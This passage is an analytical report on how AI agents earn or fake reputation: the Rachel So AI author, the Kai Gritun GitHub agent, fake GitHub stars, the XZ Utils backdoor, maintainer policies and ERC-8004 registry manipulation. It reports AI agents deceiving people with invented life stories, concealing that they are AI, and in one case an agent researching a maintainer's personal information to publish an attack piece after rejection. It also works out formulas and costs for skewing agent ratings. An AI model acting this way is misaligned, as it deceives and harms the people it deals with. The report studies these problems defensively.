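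Such a check makes fully automated accounts harder to run, but a passkey does not show that its holder has only one account, so one person could approve dozens. The Zurich team, whose members reviewed every comment by hand, could have passed the checks and continued. Stopping this would require something closer to a personhood credential, which would limit how many accounts each person could verify.

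Stronger checks would be a greater burden on people who need anonymity. Someone who has survived a sexual assault may be willing to discuss it on Reddit only because nobody can connect the account with their name. Readers can't tell such a story from one that an AI model has invented, yet asking for identification might silence only the honest author. Huffman said that Reddit wants to confirm that a person is behind an account, not who that person is. But age-verification laws may force it to check identity documents in the United Kingdom, Australia and some US states, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), although the company prefers other methods.

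Karma thresholds place more of the burden on new users. A subreddit may reject a newcomer's honest question until they have earned 50 karma elsewhere. This is a form of the "paying dues" that Friedman and Resnick analysed, but AI makes the requirement much easier for attackers to meet. The Zurich accounts earned roughly six to nine karma per comment, depending on which count of their comments is right. At that rate, an AI-run account would reach 50 karma after six to nine comments.

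## Two AI agents that built a record: Rachel So and Kai Gritun

The AI-run accounts on r/changemyview earned karma from real people by telling invented life stories. Other AI agents have earned recognition for work that was at least partly real. In 2025, three researchers created an AI author named Rachel So and posted its papers online. In early 2026, an AI agent using the name Kai Gritun contributed working code to well-known software projects. Most of the recognition came from people who had no part in creating these invented identities.

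### Rachel So

In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) tested whether an AI author could gain academic recognition. They chose the name "Rachel So", an anagram of "e-scholar", because it looks like an ordinary person's name, and checked that nobody else in the field published under it. They rejected names such as "Rachel AI-Generated" because they expected prejudice against AI to reduce the response. They then set up a Google Scholar profile under the name.

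Every Rachel So paper carries a notice that begins "Rachel So is an AI scientist". Neither the Google Scholar profile nor a citation in someone else's bibliography makes clear that the author is an AI.

Most publishers forbid AI authors, so the team put the papers on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar's software found them. At first, a script turned the output of ScholarQA, a program that summarises research literature, into finished papers. Later the team used an agent running Anthropic's Claude 4.5. The papers are about ten pages long and mostly discuss AI in academic publishing. The team avoided medicine and the natural sciences, where mistakes could cause harm. The team says both systems guaranteed that every cited work exists, but it reports no independent check of whether the papers describe those works correctly.

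The first paper appeared on March 11, 2025. The team reports more than ten papers by October in its abstract and 13 in its main text, and its list of publications up to November has 16 titles.

These papers attracted few citations. The first one the team documented was in a bachelor's thesis at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, dated August 26, 2025. The team thinks the student probably didn't realise that an AI had written the source. The team mentions "a handful of citations" in all but does not list the others. *Project Rachel* cites one of Rachel So's papers on publishers' policies, so at least one citation comes from Rachel So's creators.

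On August 16, 2025, the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript, apparently without knowing that the reviewer was an AI. The team declined without telling the editor why the invitation was a mistake. If the team had accepted, an AI agent would have helped decide whether to publish another researcher's work.

The team also reports that the AI search engine Perplexity ranked one of the papers as its top source in November. But the search phrase, "policy for AI-generated content in academic journals", was almost identical to the paper's title.

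Rachel So is a single case, observed for a few months in a field that is unusually interested in AI authors. The team had no comparison, such as similar papers under an unknown human's name, so the team can't show whether being an AI made a difference. Monperrus and colleagues also want publishers to accept AI authors, which gives them a reason to emphasise Rachel So's success. The invitation shows that a journal can mistake an AI for a qualified human reviewer, but not how often this happens. The team suggests reserving ORCID identifiers for humans, with stronger checks, and creating a separate identifier for AI authors.

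### Kai Gritun

Most open-source software projects are on GitHub, a site where anyone can propose a change to a project's code by submitting a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide whether to merge the change into the code. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, explains that contributions have become valuable to programmers because recruiters use them to find and screen candidates. People can now ask an AI model to pick interesting projects, find problems and submit fixes, even if they have never used the software.

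The Kai Gritun account appeared on GitHub on February 1, 2026. In *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, a report for the security company Socket, Gooding writes that the account opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects within two weeks. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that these led to 23 code changes in 22 projects. Maintainers of Nx, a widely used tool for building software, and of a popular add-on for the code checker ESLint accepted its work.

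The agent then emailed Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the database PouchDB. It introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, offered to fix problems in his projects, and cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", the agent software that many Moltbook users ran. Lawson knew it was an AI only from the email. Its GitHub profile did not mention this, so maintainers who saw just the profile and the code could easily have assumed it was a person.

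Six merged pull requests are weak evidence of an agent's reliability unless the reader also knows how many failed. Bathija (2026), in *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, reports that pull requests to OpenClaw rose from two a week in December 2025 to 3,400 a week by February. The share that maintainers merged fell from about 48 per cent to less than 9.3 per cent. At 9.3 per cent, an agent would need to submit about 65 pull requests of average quality to get six merged. That is easily done, since one contributor submitted 106 in a single day. These figures come from Greptile, which sells AI code review.

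Socket described Kai Gritun's activity as reputation farming, meaning it was designed to make the account look trustworthy. The account advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, so whoever was behind it may simply have wanted customers. CSO Online does not identify them or report their explanation.

Socket sells tools that protect companies from malicious open-source code, so it benefits when companies worry about such attacks. It did not accuse Kai Gritun of submitting malicious code, and it acknowledged that the projects had received real improvements. It was concerned that other agents could use the same method to gain trust and then abuse it. Later that month, a different AI agent attempted malicious contributions to several projects, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of the monitoring company Datadog.

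### Merged code compared with GitHub stars

GitHub users can give a project a star to bookmark it or show approval. Developers often consider star counts when choosing software, and experiments have found that these counts can sway AI models too.

In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched public activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more projects, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each project within 30 days. Sellers of fake stars find the second pattern hard to avoid because they use the same accounts for many customers and promise quick delivery.

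The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars. Some were on popular projects that had probably not bought them, since sellers' accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. The team therefore looked for projects where fake stars made up most of the stars gained in at least one month and over a tenth of the project's total, and found 18,617. At the peak, in July 2024, these projects made up about one in six of those that gained 50 or more stars that month.

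By January 2025, about 90 per cent of the 18,617 projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample. Judging by their names, most were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The high deletion rate suggests the method finds bad projects, but it doesn't prove that every suspected star was fake. One member of the team works at Socket, which has added the detector to its product.

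Accounts that gave fake stars rarely opened pull requests, and about 78 per cent of them did almost nothing except star projects. A star takes one click, whereas getting code into an established project requires a maintainer's approval. Merged code is therefore much better evidence of real interaction than a star. But the data end in 2024, and AI agents have since made pull requests far easier to produce. Willison (2026) noted that GitHub reported 220 million merged pull requests a month in late 2026, a sharp rise.

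A merged pull request also means little if the contributor controls the project, since anyone can create a project and approve their own code. Other ways to make a profile look impressive are even easier. Pursell (2024), in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, warned that accounts were commenting on or approving pull requests that maintainers had closed long before, which made the accounts appear to have helped. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) describes users who display invented achievement badges or another person's statistics. Judging a contributor therefore requires looking at the contributions themselves.

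### Whether good work shows that an agent is trustworthy

One view is that good work deserves credit whoever did it. A correct fix helps users just as much if an AI agent wrote it, and maintainers can read and test the code before accepting it. AI-written code has also improved. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of the pull requests he now receives involve AI. Early AI-written fixes often missed the real cause of a problem, but over the past year most have been close to right.

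An AI agent made the same argument after Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected its code in early 2026. The project was not accepting contributions from AI agents. The agent published an article complaining that he had closed the pull request though nothing was wrong with the code. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it had searched for personal information about him to use in the attack. It apologised the next day, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. Even if the code was as good as the agent claimed, Shambaugh could not have learned from reviewing it how the agent would react to rejection.

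The strongest reason for caution is the attack on XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools used by many Linux systems. One volunteer had maintained it since 2009. In October 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects.

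*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes other accounts that wrote to the project's mailing list in support of the attack, probably to add credibility and pressure the maintainer. If one party ran all the accounts, this was a small Sybil attack alongside the real work. By December 2022 Jia Tan could merge code without the maintainer's help, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), and in March 2023 he published his first release.

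In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let the attackers into affected computers without a valid password. Jia Tan disguised the malicious code as test data and put the script that activated it in the release package but not in the project's public code, so someone who reviewed only the public code would have missed the script. A Microsoft developer discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins were using too much processing power.

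*Beneath the Mask* (2025) reports that most of Jia Tan's apparently legitimate contributions are still in XZ Utils. The contributions were good enough to keep, but they did not predict what he would do once he could publish releases.

Requiring a long record can even raise the proportion of attackers among trusted contributors. Suppose one in 10,000 newcomers is a patient attacker, and a project gives special access to anyone who completes 50 good contributions. If 10 per cent of honest newcomers and all the attackers get that far, attackers will make up about one in 1,000 of those who qualify, ten times their share of newcomers. This happens because the requirement excludes careless and impatient people but not attackers who are willing to do the work.

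Socket's comparison between Jia Tan and Kai Gritun is useful but somewhat overstated. Socket argued that an agent can now build the same reputation in far less time, but Kai Gritun had about one accepted change in each of 22 projects, which is very different from years of work with one maintainer. CSO Online does not report that any project gave the account permission to merge its own code. The greater danger may be that one person could now do what Jia Tan did on many projects at once. Whoever was behind Jia Tan spent nearly two and a half years on the attack, and AI agents could contribute to dozens of projects for just as long, letting the person running them exploit whichever project trusted them first.

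A maintainer can give an agent credit for a good fix without giving it more access. Accepting a small fix mainly requires confidence in the code, which the maintainer can check. Letting an agent publish releases requires confidence in what it will do later, and a way to hold the person or organization behind it accountable if something goes wrong.

### How maintainers have responded

Most new rules aim to reduce the number of poor contributions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Contributors disclosed their use of AI in only 14 per cent of cases. Maintainers' reasons for rejecting the code ranged from technical failures to "looks AI to me", so some labels may be wrong. The study covers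 only pull requests labelled as slop, so it can't show how often people disclose AI use when their code is good.

Some projects accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it. McGugan, a software developer, requires such pull requests to name the AI agent and link to a discussion in which he has already approved the solution. Kubernetes, a project that makes software for running applications across many computers, sets a stricter rule in *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026). A human contributor must be able to explain the code personally, or maintainers will close the pull request. The project also checks whether every listed co-author has signed its legal agreement for contributors, which an AI agent cannot do. This check does not catch an agent that poses as a person or a contributor who leaves the agent off the list.

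Other projects restrict newcomers. Godot Engine (2026), which makes software for building video games, decided to bar new contributors from adding features or making major changes without permission. It counts anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests as new. This lets maintainers get to know people through small fixes, but a capable AI agent can easily make four small fixes. Account age is also an unreliable safeguard. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that accounts that had posted hidden malicious instructions for AI agents were typically almost three years old.

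GitHub added settings in 2026 that let projects restrict who can open pull requests and limit how many an outsider can have open, according to the changelog entries cited in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026). A per-project limit would have made little difference to Kai Gritun, which rarely opened more than one pull request in the same project. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) argues that such limits reduce volume without solving the problem of trust. Both the XZ Utils backdoor and the more recent Shai-Hulud worm spread through releases from accounts that projects already trusted. Chiang wants more people reviewing code and tighter control over what each account may do.

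Detailed requirements can also be easier for AI agents to meet than for people. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* reports that the AutoGPT project warned it would close any pull request that did not follow its template. AI agents followed the template, while human contributors sometimes needed more leeway.

Vouching schemes rely on personal judgement instead. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that blocks outsiders until an existing contributor vouches for them. Willison (2026) explains that contributors can also "denounce" bad users to block them, and that each project chooses how to make these decisions. Like the reputation formulas that start from trusted nodes, Vouch resists Sybils but disadvantages honest newcomers without connections. It would probably not have stopped Jia Tan, because his early work gave people good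 reason to vouch for him.

Projects can share their Vouch lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. This saves newcomers from proving themselves repeatedly, but it also lets one project's mistake spread to others. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, the developer rosslazer describes building a program that collects these lists from across GitHub and gives each user a score. Vouches from projects with more stars count for more, and the developer planned to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. An attacker could create a project, buy stars for it and use it to vouch for an AI agent. The agent's score would then depend on fake stars, although merged code was supposed to be a better signal than stars.

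Some projects have removed the financial incentive to contribute, but the incentive to build a reputation remains. The maintainer of curl, a data transfer tool, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after estimating that fewer than 5 per cent of those received in 2025 were legitimate. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a report can take two to eight hours to handle. Even at two hours each, maintainers would spend 40 hours to find one legitimate report in 20. ESLint has also stopped paying contributors (Gooding, 2026, *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*).

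MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that the drawing tool tldraw and the AI project Flue no longer accept pull requests from outsiders, partly because AI usually generates them. Their maintainers prefer to use their own AI agents. Refusing outside code prevents strangers from farming reputation on these projects, but it also prevents honest beginners from earning trust there by contributing.

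## The ERC-8004 registry of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a technical standard meant to give AI agents an identity and a track record that anyone can look up in one place. On GitHub, by contrast, anyone who wanted to judge Kai Gritun had to piece together its record from dozens of projects. The standard works on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are databases that many independent computers keep in agreement so that no single company can alter or delete the records. Its registries went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two blockchains with lower fees.

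The standard is for cases where an agent has to choose a supplier, such as another agent that sells market data, that its principal has never dealt with. Other protocols let agents describe their skills and exchange messages, but they don't help an agent decide which others to trust.

### The three registries

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token, which the agent's owner holds in a blockchain wallet. The token can point to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its services. Anyone can register an agent by paying the blockchain's transaction fee.

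The Reputation Registry stores feedback. Each record contains a number and can have two tags that name what the number measures, such as "uptime". Reviewers can link to a file with more details, including proof of payment, but they don't have to. They can revoke their feedback later, which marks the record as revoked without deleting it. The registry calculates an agent's average rating for anyone who asks.

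The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task and compares the results. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working deployment of it on the three blockchains by mid-May 2026, so clients had only the feedback to judge agents by.

The Reputation Registry bars only an agent's owner and authorised operators from giving it feedback. This rule applies to wallet addresses, so an owner can get around it by opening another wallet.

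Earlier drafts were stricter. The original proposal, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), required an agent to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback. A later draft published by Ethereum kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. Its designers acknowledged that authorisation would only partly reduce spam, since a dishonest owner could authorise their own Sybils. One contributor to *ERC-8004*, a forum thread about the proposal, argued for dropping the requirement because it would discourage feedback without improving it.

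The version that launched has neither the authorisation requirement nor the 0–100 limit. Requiring authorisation had a serious flaw, because an agent could refuse to let dissatisfied clients rate it. But it also prevented strangers from lowering a competitor's score with bad ratings, which anyone with a wallet can now do.

### Registered agents and working agents

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. The October revision of their study, first released in June, counts 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

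| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent have no registration file at all, and almost half came from transactions that registered several agents at once, in one case 182. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain do have a valid file, but few of these files list a service. The same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears on 49,187 agents, nearly all on that blockchain. A listed service is only the owner's claim, and according to Ethereum's draft, the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are safe.

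Registering agents in bulk is not necessarily an attack. A wallet associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses, so it was probably registering agents for the platform's users.

The registries have grown since May, but counts of their size disagree. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 blockchains on August 3. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, reported more than 550,000 identities by October. That month, the data company ASPERN's dashboard showed 941,317 registrations, of which 22 per cent had a readable file. Jin and colleagues' August figure for Base is about 10,000 lower than Xiong and colleagues' May figure, so at least some of these sources must be counting different things.

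OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95 per cent of agents in Ethereum's registry had no reviewers as of June 9, and nearly nine in ten of the rest had exactly one. Some people who replied pointed out that agents may deal with one another without recording it on a blockchain. High fees may also discourage feedback on Ethereum, since Base has far more of it.

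### Selling an agent's identity

Because an agent's identity is a token, its owner can sell it along with the agent's feedback. The buyer gets the ratings but not necessarily the software or the people that earned them. A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread gave the example of someone who buys a trading agent with a score of 100 and then loses money because the market has changed.

The agent's later clients face a greater risk, since they may not realise that it has changed hands. The blockchain records every transfer of a token, so a client could ignore feedback from before the latest transfer. This wouldn't help if the seller gave the buyer the secret key to the wallet that holds the token, because that leaves no record of a transfer. An owner can also keep the token and edit the registration file to direct clients to completely different software.

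Nobody has measured how often owners sell identities for their reputations. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) records 1,961 transfers involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents. About 83 per cent took place within a day and a half of the first registration, before the agents had time to earn a reputation, so most were probably owners moving or distributing newly registered identities. The dataset doesn't include transfer prices, so it can't be used to count sales.

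Whitewashing is even simpler than buying a reputation. A badly rated agent can register again and look like the 95 per cent of agents on Ethereum that have no feedback. A proposed add-on, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would link an agent's registrations on different blockchains to one main identity. Penalties would stay with the main identity even if the owner removed the penalised registration. This would deter whitewashing only if owners could not easily get another main identity.

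### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that an average rating must meet if attackers may try to manipulate it:

- Commensurability: all the ratings in the average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- Robustness: a few dishonest raters cannot move the average wherever they like.
- Groundedness: each rating reflects a real dealing that others can verify.
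- Economic soundness: manipulating the average costs more than the attacker can gain from it.

They conclude that the average rating in the Reputation Registry meets none of them.

The ratings are not directly comparable because reviewers can use any scale. If one gives 4 out of 5 and another gives an equivalent 80 out of 100, the registry's average is 42. Scales differ even among ratings with the same tag. The 19 ratings on Ethereum tagged "review" range from 3 to 100, with a median of 4. On Base, 764 records have values above 100, and 730 of these report revenue. The designers allowed any scale so that people could record many kinds of measurement, but this makes an overall average meaningless.

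Agents registered on more than one blockchain provide another way to check the scores. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their average scores on the two were almost uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 means identical rankings). If both scores reflected how reliable an agent was, they should agree more closely. However, nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare. The comparison also relies on owners' own claims about which registrations belong to the same agent.

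Few ratings are based on an interaction that others can verify. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of the feedback includes neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Because honest reviewers might not bother to attach evidence, Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets agents make small payments. These payments are usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2 per cent of the reviewers had made one, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the feedback. The reviewers who wrote the other 94.9 per cent therefore cannot have bought anything through x402 with the wallet they reviewed from, though some may have used a free service, paid in another currency or paid from a different wallet.

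### How to move an average rating

The registry accepts values up to 10³⁸, a 1 followed by 38 zeros, in either direction. A single rating can therefore move an agent's average to any realistic level. If an agent has n ratings that average m, an attacker who wants the average to be τ submits one rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

Suppose an agent has 100 ratings that average 60. To raise the average to 90 with one more rating, the attacker submits 3,090, which is 101 × 90 − 100 × 60.

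The same formula lets a single rating ruin a good score. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings, with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. More honest ratings would provide almost no protection, because the attacker would only have to enter a more negative number.

A cap on ratings would prevent this but would still allow an attacker to submit many ratings at the cap. If the cap is c, the number of ratings needed to raise the average to τ is

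k = n(τ − m)/(c − τ),

rounded up to a whole number. This is the formula for false star ratings on a shopping site, with a different maximum. If an agent has eight ratings that average 80 and the cap is 100, the attacker needs 8 × 10/10, or eight more ratings at the cap, to reach 90. For the agent with 100 ratings that average 60, the attacker would need 300.

Ratings range from 0 to 100, so damaging a good score takes far fewer ratings than improving a mediocre one. An agent with 100 ratings averaging 85 needs 50 more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. An agent with 100 ratings averaging 95 falls below 90 after only six more ratings of 0, because a 0 is much further from the average than a 100 is.

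Few agents have close to 100 ratings. Xiong and colleagues applied the capped formula to ratings that appeared to use a 0–100 scale. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

An attacker does not need Sybils, because the registry averages feedback records rather than reviewers and one wallet can rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

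### What an attack costs

An attacker has to pay only the transaction fee. Since the median agent needs one rating, the median attack cost is the median fee for submitting one, which is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The $12 that bought one fake review in the earlier Amazon example would pay for about 4,400 ratings on Base.

Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with what agents earn. Among agents on Base with payments traceable to them, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, about 259 times the cost of an attack. An attacker would gain only the extra sales that came from a better score. But the figure leaves out payments through shared wallets and escrow services, so some agents had earned more.

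Ratings cost so little that even a tiny gain would cover them. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049, or an average of about 5 cents each. One extra sale at that price would pay for about 20 ratings. But ratings would lead to that sale only if buyers chose agents by their scores, and there is little evidence about how often they do.

### Reviewers with the same funder

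To estimate how much manipulation had already happened, Xiong and colleagues looked at where reviewers' wallets first received money from. A new wallet needs a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain records who sent it. Someone who creates 50 wallets to write fake feedback will often fund them all from the same source.

The team grouped reviewers whose money came from the same first funder, either directly or through another reviewer. For example, if wallet A was the first to fund reviewer B, and B was the first to fund reviewer C, then B and C belong to the same group. The team also combined groups on different blockchains that had the same funder. It then flagged the reviewers in these groups as Sybils and recalculated every agent's score without their feedback.

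| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most rated agents would lose their entire record. One funder on BNB Smart Chain financed 20 reviewer wallets that wrote roughly three-quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain (21,863 records about 312 agents).

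The clearest sign of coordination is on the Base blockchain, where one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, a program that runs on the chain. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Independent customers would be very unlikely to behave so uniformly.

### How reliable the funding test is

A shared funder does not prove that one person controls the wallets. If a platform sent 1,000 real new users a few cents each for fees, and they then rated the agents they had used, the funding test would treat them as a single campaign. An exchange that sends customers' withdrawals from one ordinary wallet could create the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues report no test on wallets whose owners they knew, so the method's error rate is unknown. They describe the flagged reviewers in their abstract as showing coordinated Sybil behaviour,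 but call the groups "candidate" campaigns in their methods, which fits the evidence better.

Their own payment data give a reason for caution about the funding test. On Base, 770 feedback records included proof of payment, and the test flagged 713 of them, or 92.6 per cent, the same rate as for records without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are worthless because reviewers can enter anything they like, but 668 of the records contain a payment code that matches a real x402 payment into an agent marketplace's escrow service. The test did not flag 57 of the 770 records, so it must have flagged at least 611 that refer to real payments.

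One possible explanation is that some reviewers were real customers whose wallets the same platform had funded. One party may also have bought services from its own agents to make the feedback look genuine, or reviewers may have copied the codes from other people's payments. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, and each has very different implications for the flagged feedback.

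The effect on scores also varies in a way that simple self-promotion doesn't explain. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 points on Base. In the group of 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, 73 per cent of the ratings were exactly 70, which seems odd if the aim was to promote an agent.

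The evidence of deliberate promotion is strongest on Ethereum. Among rated agents there, flagged reviewers had rated 81 per cent of those with a valid file and a service, but only 9 per cent of those with no file. Agents with a service are the ones a buyer might hire. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated nearly all the rated agents, including 11,618 with no file and so no listed way for clients to contact them. Someone may have been testing software there, or building up records for later use.

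Some of the flagged feedback may come from monitoring services that automatically check whether agents respond. Liu found that one address wrote 645 of the 980 feedback records for the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. Common tags in those records include "liveness-check" and "oracle-screening". Liu marks such high-volume reviewers in the dataset but warns that the mark does not establish malice. If a monitoring service used 20 wallets, its feedback might be honest, but it should not be counted as the opinion of 20 independent clients.

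The funding test can also miss attackers. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts from the list of possible funders, so their main figures do not link the 80 nearly identical wallets on Base through the contract that funded them. They found that group through a separate analysis. An attacker who knows about the test could also fund each wallet through a different route, though this would take more effort than funding them all at once.

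Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether manipulated scores had led anyone to hire a bad agent or lose money, and left that question to future research.

### The designers' reply

In Ethereum's draft, the standard's designers describe their contribution as making feedback public and putting it in a common format. They did not intend the plain average to be a trustworthy score, and expected others to build reputation systems on this feedback, for example by deciding which reviewers to trust. CryptoSlate describes a shared record from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can each calculate their own scores, and reports that the design assumes people will try to game it.

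The current standard also requires anyone who requests an average to supply a list of reviewers. This is to avoid Sybil attacks and spam, according to the documentation for a software kit, docs.rs' *erc8004 0.3.4*. A client who lists ten trusted reviewers gets the average of only their ratings, which Sybils outside the list cannot change.

This answers part of the criticism, since the manipulation formulas assume that the client counts everybody's feedback. But a careless developer can easily satisfy the requirement without filtering anything, by requesting the full list of an agent's reviewers from the registry and sending it back. A client that filters carefully will probably learn nothing about an agent with only one reviewer, because that reviewer is unlikely to be on its trusted list. Xiong and colleagues add that the systems for rating reviewers, which the designers expected to emerge,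 do not yet exist.

Some developers have begun to filter the data themselves. A site for browsing the registry, run by the company Quicknode, counts only unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100 with approved tags. This filter would exclude a rating of 3,090 but not 300 ratings of 100. Another project, Helixa, calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the registry's average.

Later in the *ERC-8004* thread, the developer of CardZero, a payment wallet for agents, explained that his version of the Reputation Registry does not calculate an average. Instead, each rating includes a digital fingerprint of the published rules the reviewer claims to have followed, so a client can select ratings based on the same rules. This makes ratings easier to compare, but a dishonest reviewer can cite the rules without following them.

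ERC-8004 leaves the filtering to others. CryptoSlate points out that the companies with the best filters could become new gatekeepers, even though the standard was supposed to let agents find one another without a central authority.

### Proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the identity and reputation registries. For identities, they want a standard test of whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders. For feedback, they want each tag to have a fixed unit and range, which would stop people from averaging ratings out of 5 with ratings out of 100.

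They also recommend replacing the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores the most extreme ratings, and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. One extreme rating moves a median much less than an average, and an attacker has to supply about half of all the ratings to control it. But an agent with two honest ratings gets little protection, because three false ones are enough to control its median and cost less than a cent on Base. Even for the agent with 1,552 ratings, a false majority would cost about $4 in fees. A limit on each reviewer would add the cost and trouble of funding a separate wallet for every rating.

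Another recommendation is to require each rating to refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. This would exclude reviewers who had no dealings with anyone, but it wouldn't exclude owners who pay their own agents, since that costs them only the fees. If a rating's weight depended on the amount paid, owners could give their own ratings more weight by sending larger sums back and forth. CryptoSlate raises the related concern that big spenders would look more trustworthy than they are.

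Xiong and colleagues also suggest requiring reviewers to put down a deposit, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed their feedback. Changing a score would then cost more when more money depends on it. A rating design called Anduin has the same aim.

Finally, they want the registry to limit each principal's influence, rather than each wallet's, by grouping reviewers who share a funder or a verified identity. Grouping by funder might count a platform's 1,000 real customers as one reviewer. Grouping by verified identity would avoid this but would require proof of who runs each wallet.

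Other developers want agents to put down a deposit. In the *ERC-8004* thread, the developers of AgentBond describe a test version in which an agent locks up funds before it accepts a job. If the agent fails, the client receives the money. Two out of three reviewers can settle a dispute, so the system depends on the reviewers being independent. Like entry fees, deposits also make it harder for honest newcomers with little money to get started.

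AgentValve, the system proposed by Zhang and colleagues, limits what buyers can lose instead of trying to calculate a reliable score. It records trust as an amount of money that one participant extends to another. Apart from some starting amounts, a buyer's trust in a seller grows when the buyer pays the seller and then gives good feedback. A payment can go through only if a chain of participants connects the buyer to the seller with enough unused trust between them. The payment reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback makes it available again, while bad feedback removes it permanently.

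If two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to an attacker, and the attacker creates 10,000 Sybils that extend $1,000 of trust to one another, honest buyers using AgentValve can still have at most $20 at risk with the attacker and its Sybils. This is because every payment to them must pass through one of the two $10 links. In simulations with up to 10,000 Sybils, losses stayed within this kind of limit. Like other designs that resist Sybils by giving up symmetry, AgentValve needs somebody to choose a set of trusted participants at the start.

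AgentValve is also expensive for small purchases. Zhang and colleagues estimate that approving a typical payment would cost $0.04 to $0.21 at the price of ether when they wrote. The low end is about the size of the average x402 payment on Base, and the high end is several times larger, so the system would make sense mainly for larger payments or on a blockchain with much lower fees.

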